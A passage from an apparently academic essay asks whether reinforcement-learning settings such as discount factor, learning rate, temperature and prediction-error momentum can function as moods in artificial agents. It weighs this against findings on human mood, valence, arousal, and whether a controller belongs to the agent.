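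He proposes that psychologists and engineers agree on test scenarios in advance. An agent's "fear" of a slippery slope, for example, should decrease with each safe crossing. If a signal passes, researchers should accept the result even if they dislike the label. This would stop designers from choosing a label first and a convenient test afterwards.

Such tests for moods must rely on effects that are well established in people, and there may not be enough of these yet. Broekens suggests biasing an agent's prediction errors upward and checking whether it explores more, because people in a good mood tend to focus on the big picture. But in their foraging experiment, van Dooren and colleagues found that people exploited more as they came to feel better. An agent that explored more would pass Broekens's test but fail one based on that experiment.

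Broekens also asks why a mood should act on settings. It could instead directly change the agent's estimates for its actions, or the reward from which the agent learns. The experiments by Michely and colleagues and by Eldar and Niv favour changing the reward.

### Pleasant, unpleasant or neither

A discount factor has no positive or negative valence. The same γ of 0.99 can be used by a robot pursuing a distant reward or one avoiding a distant pit. A high learning rate has no valence either, since it may follow a run of outcomes that were better or worse than expected. If a mood must be good or bad, these settings can't be moods by themselves.

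These settings may have more in common with arousal, the dimension of mood that runs from sleepy to excited. Van Dooren and colleagues linked rising arousal to exploration, and *What is in the feedback?* suggests that arousal might explain when mood changes the learning rate. If so, a setting could correspond to one dimension of a mood but not the other. Both findings need replication before anyone relies heavily on them.

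A running comparison of rewards with expectations does have a sign, and it tracks how people say they feel. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* fitted a model to happiness ratings from four datasets: one laboratory, two online and one clinical. In all four, happiness depended more on prediction errors than on the expected values of gambles, confirming an earlier finding. On average, the model explained about two-thirds of the variation in the laboratory and online ratings and about half in the clinical ratings.

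A sign alone is not enough to make a setting a mood. The gap between a room's temperature and the thermostat's target has a sign, as does the gap between an agent's entropy and its target. The choice of positive direction can also be a convention. An engineer could store the momentum agent's mood with its sign reversed and subtract it from each reward instead of adding it. The agent would behave exactly as before, but its good moods would be stored as negative numbers.

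Under this change, the momentum agent still values whatever it meets next more highly after good surprises, and so seeks it out more. This fits Trimmer and colleagues' description of a disposition to make positive evaluations. The entropy gap changes the randomness of choices without making anything seem better. A functional account of valence can therefore distinguish momentum from the entropy gap, provided it is based on how the agent uses the signal.

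The meaning of a mood value of zero is harder to settle. Suppose a robot has to keep visiting a station where it loses 5 points every time. Once it expects this, its prediction errors are zero, and so is a mood computed from them. But a person in constant pain may fully expect it and still be miserable. Carrillo and colleagues describe their own model, in which mood follows the average value of actions after subtracting their costs, so this robot's mood would settle at −5. If the designer added 10 points to every reward, it would settle at +5. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, yet here it would change the robot's mood from bad to good.

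Even a solution to this problem would explain only what makes a state function as positive or negative. Someone who holds that valence is felt pleasantness would still need to know whether the robot feels anything, which can't be determined from the sign of a running average.

### Does the controller belong to the agent or to its trainer?

Suppose an engineer watches the delivery robot's results and turns a dial to change its temperature. The dial affects everything the robot does, but it would be odd to say that the robot is in a mood because she turned it. Now suppose she replaces herself with a program on a remote server that follows the same rule, and later moves the program onto the robot's own chip. The robot behaves the same way throughout, and the controller's location can't matter much to a functionalist.

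Timing seems more important. A person's serotonin-releasing cells are part of her, even though they are separate from much of the circuitry whose learning they affect, and they keep working throughout her life. Evolution shaped human temperament, but it isn't part of any person and doesn't respond to how someone's week is going. A controller that keeps responding to an agent's experience while the agent does its job is more like the serotonin cells, while one that shapes the agent's weights during training and then disappears is more like evolution. An agent that never stops learning, such as the one in Schweighofer and Doya's proposal, has no separate training period, so there is a stronger case for counting its controller as part of the agent.

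Li and colleagues draw a related distinction between two kinds of system. In the first, emotion is a condition, such as a label that sets a program's tone. The program usually receives it once and keeps it until the output is finished, which they consider a limitation because emotions change. In the second, emotional signals are part of the loop of perception, memory and decision, and can adjust attention, goals or search depth as the system runs. Fumarola and Ruan's later agent is mostly of the first kind, since something outside it has to choose its mood.

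Several agents receive their settings as an input to the policy. Xu and colleagues' agent did much worse when they adapted γ without giving it to the policy as an input, and Agent57 needs an input specifying which of its 32 policies to follow. Unlike a setting that appears only in the learning rule, an input can affect what an agent does while its weights are frozen.

Receiving a setting is not enough to make it the agent's own mood. Suppose two robots have identical frozen networks, and each receives the number 0.2 as its level of caution. A customer typed in the first robot's number, while the second robot's number comes from a running record of its recent collisions and deliveries. They will act alike for now, but after a morning of collisions and failed deliveries, only the second robot's number will change. The customer's number works like an instruction. The second robot's number depends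 on the robot's own experience and also affects its behaviour, so it is a much better candidate for a mood.

A mood can also affect an agent without arriving through a labelled input. A person's irritability affects how she hears a remark even when she has not noticed that she is irritable. Similarly, a recurrent network with frozen weights and no controller could carry a summary of recent successes and failures in its internal activity. If that activity made the robot more cautious in every task after a bad run, it would belong to the agent more clearly than most of the controllers do. An engineer who inspected only γ, the learning rate and the temperature would not find it.
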